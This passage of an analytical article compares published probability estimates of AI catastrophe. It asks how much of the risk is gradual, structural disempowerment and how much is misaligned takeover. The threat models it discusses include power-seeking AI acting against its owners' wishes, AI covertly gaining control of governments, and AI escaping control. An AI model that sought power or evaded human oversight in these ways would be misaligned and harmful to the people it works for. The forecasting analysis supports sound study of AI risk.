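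But misaligned AI could win that competition as easily as obedient AI could make people unnecessary. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or some other fast takeover. Critch's rule would count that future as loss of control if people lost control of AI. Duvenaud could therefore think gradual disempowerment is very likely while his view still implies a small structural share in the weak sense.

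He also said that his intuitions about whether competition or a single power would win were very weak, and that no one should take his answer very seriously. Most of his 70% to 80% estimate depends on that answer.

### Disempowerment without a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of misaligned takeover at about 40%. When a commenter on the post where he gave that figure asked what the other 60% would look like, he replied that, without a misaligned takeover, he didn't expect people to lose power to AI systems unless people had appointed those systems as their successors. He thought such a loss was possible, but not likely enough to change much about how he communicates the risk.

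Greenblatt's definition of takeover explains part of this. It includes cases where AI systems carefully gain control of governments without violence, in ways that citizens or leaders would object to if they understood, but not cases where AI systems end up with all the resources through legitimate trade. He therefore counts some futures that look gradual as takeovers. He regards the remaining gradual ones as unlikely.

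The person who had asked the question put extinction at 15% to 30% and expected about 90% of the remaining probability to be permanent disempowerment. That works out to 63% to 77% for disempowerment, or 68% to 84% of all bad outcomes. These numbers are high partly because people would count as permanently disempowered unless individuals ended up with resources on the scale of whole stars. Another participant said it wouldn't be a tragic loss if 90% of the galaxy served alien purposes and 10% went to human flourishing.

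A commenter in a separate discussion of gradual disempowerment estimated about a 40% chance of that outcome or an extreme concentration of power, and about a 10% chance of direct takeover by scheming AI. If the two don't overlap, the first makes up 80% of their sum. But an extreme concentration of power could also result from a deliberate coup, so the structural share may be much smaller.

### A high share of a small risk

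The structural share can also be high because someone is optimistic about alignment. A critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The reviewer reached this number by estimating the chance of failure at each of five steps, assuming the earlier steps had also gone badly:

| Step | Probability |
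|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training doesn't prevent catastrophic misalignment | 30% |
| Better alignment methods don't prevent it either | 30% |
| People don't shut the AI down after a near miss | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |
| All five | 2.6% |

The reviewer estimates about an 8% chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. That is 75% of the combined 10.6%, but the wording suggests that much of the 8% is misuse.

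The share would fall a lot if the reviewer were less confident about alignment. If the second and third steps each had a 50% chance of failure instead of 30%, the risk from misaligned AI would be 7.2% and the other 8% would make up only 53% of the total, even though the reviewer's opinion of the other dangers would be the same.

### Estimates that give no share

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at one in ten. Ord gives separate figures for other dangers, such as nuclear war, so an AI system that weakened nuclear deterrence would raise the nuclear war figure instead. Structural AI risk could be spread over several of his categories and cannot be separated out.

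Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI multiplies the probabilities of six premises. It gives a 65% chance that AI systems able to plan and to understand the effects of having power will be feasible by 2070, and an 80% chance that people will then have strong incentives to build them. If so, it gives a 40% chance that the systems will be hard to align, a 65% chance that they will then seek power, a 40% chance that this will disempower humanity, and a 95% chance that the disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. The resulting estimate is about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%.

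Carlsmith's estimate covers only catastrophes that satisfy all six of his premises, which require an AI that plans and seeks power against its owners' wishes. The estimate therefore excludes structural pathways by definition, not because he judged them impossible. One premise is about incentives, though, so his estimate would still include a lot of structural risk in Krueger's sense.

Most well-known estimates are even less informative about the structural share. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, gives more than a 10% chance of human extinction within the next decade. It also reports an estimate of 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and a 25% chance from Amodei that things go "really, really badly". Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all for everything from people using AI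 as a weapon to AI escaping control, but none of its examples is a structural pathway.

Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A guess at the total risk might still help someone decide how worried to be, but not how much of that worry should be about structural causes.

### A tool that comes closer to the strict sense

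None of these researchers stated a share in the strict sense. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a 2026 online tool that comes closer to eliciting one. Users enter their own probabilities for worlds where most of the danger comes from a single AI system and worlds where it comes from several. They then split the single-system worlds by whether the AI has an internal model of the danger it causes. The tool's example of an AI without such a model is a simple missile detector that a nuclear power puts in charge of retaliation.

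For each kind of world, the tool multiplies the probability of being in that world by the probability of catastrophe there. The numbers below are invented and cover only worlds in which AI makes a catastrophe more likely.

| Where most of the danger comes from | Chance of such a world | Chance of catastrophe in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several AI systems | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| One AI system without a model of the danger | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
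| One AI system with a model of the danger | 50% | 23% | 11.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 18% |

If "without a model of the danger" meant the same as "without runtime search", the strict share would be between 3%, if every catastrophe with several systems needed planning, and 36%, if none did. The tool doesn't divide that branch further. The two ideas also differ, since a program can plan its moves without modeling the danger they pose.

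The tool includes preset answers for prominent people, but an AI model generated them from public statements and the people haven't endorsed them, so they aren't evidence of what anyone believes. One commenter objected that whether the AI has a model of the danger is basically irrelevant to forecasting, because misaligned superintelligence is much more likely to cause a catastrophe than a specialised system is.

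### The estimates side by side

"Up to" in the last column means that the figure may include misuse or AI with unintended goals.

| Source | Date | Outcome | Horizon | Total | Strict share | Weak share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | Irreversibly bad future | 10 years after powerful AI | 46% | Not stated | Up to 33% or 52% |
| Christiano | 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% | Not stated | Not stated |
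| Critch | 2024 | Extinction | About 2050 | 85% | Not stated | Up to 59% |
| Duvenaud | 2025 | Loss of almost everything he values | 2100 | 70–80% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Greenblatt | After August 2025 | Misaligned takeover | Not stated | About 40% | Not stated | Not stated, but he thinks it small |
| Person who questioned Greenblatt | After August 2025 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Not stated | About 92% | Not stated | Up to 68–84% |
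| Commenter on gradual disempowerment | 2025 or later | Disempowerment, concentrated power or takeover | Not stated | About 50% | Not stated | Up to 80% |
| Reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Not stated for the total | About 10.6% | Not stated | Up to 75% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 10% | Not stated | Not stated |
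| Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% | Excluded by definition | Excluded by definition |
| Hubinger | 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hinton | Reported in 2026 | Extinction | Not stated | 10–20% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% | Not stated | Not stated |

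### Similar shares, very different beliefs

The shares for Critch, Christiano in 2023 and the reviewer look fairly similar, at up to 59%, 52% and 75%. But the three disagree greatly about how dangerous the world would be if misaligned AI didn't take over. One way to compare their views is to divide each person's probability of other catastrophes by the probability that early loss of control, takeover or misalignment doesn't cause a catastrophe first. For Critch, that is 50 ÷ (100 − 35), or 77%.

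| | Catastrophe from losing control of AI | Other AI catastrophe | Other AI catastrophe if the first doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | 35% | 50% | 77% |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | 24% | 31% |
| Reviewer | 2.6% | 8% | 8% |

If alignment were solved, Critch would still expect extinction, while the reviewer would be fairly confident that people would be fine. Yet the reviewer's estimate of the structural share is the highest of the three. Someone's estimate of the share can be high because they think structural pathways are dangerous or because they think misaligned AI isn't, so it is a poor measure of how much they worry about structural pathways.

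The share also depends on which outcomes are counted. Christiano gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI, with 11 percentage points from takeover and nine from other causes. Causes other than takeover therefore make up 45% of his estimated risk of most people dying, compared with 52% of his estimated risk of an irreversibly bad future. Including outcomes in which people survive affects the share more for Duvenaud and for the person who questioned Greenblatt, because both consider it a catastrophe if people survive but AI decides nearly everything.

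### Who publishes a breakdown

People who think a pathway is important are more likely to give it a separate estimate. Critch wrote his essay because he thought effective altruists were neglecting industrial dehumanization, and Duvenaud was interviewed about his paper on gradual disempowerment. Greenblatt discussed disempowerment without takeover only after someone brought it up, and he didn't estimate its likelihood. One person who replied to Christiano in 2023 had similar overall figures but was more sceptical of catastrophes without takeover, because they thought it would take "active effort" to derail the world. They didn't give a separate estimate for those catastrophes either.

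The three shares from Critch, Christiano and the reviewer average 62%. A collection of published breakdowns would miss researchers who kept their estimates private. For example, if ten such researchers thought the share was 5%, including them would lower the average to 18%.

Readers will also underestimate structural risk if they treat everything outside Ord's and Carlsmith's numbers as zero. Both set out to estimate the risk from unaligned or power-seeking AI, but their numbers became well known as estimates of AI risk in general. Herrington describes a similar blind spot among the people who built the online tool. They realised they had been assuming that dangerous AI would intend harm, and had hardly thought about powerful, otherwise aligned AI making a mistake. After thinking about it, they considered such mistakes significantly more likely.
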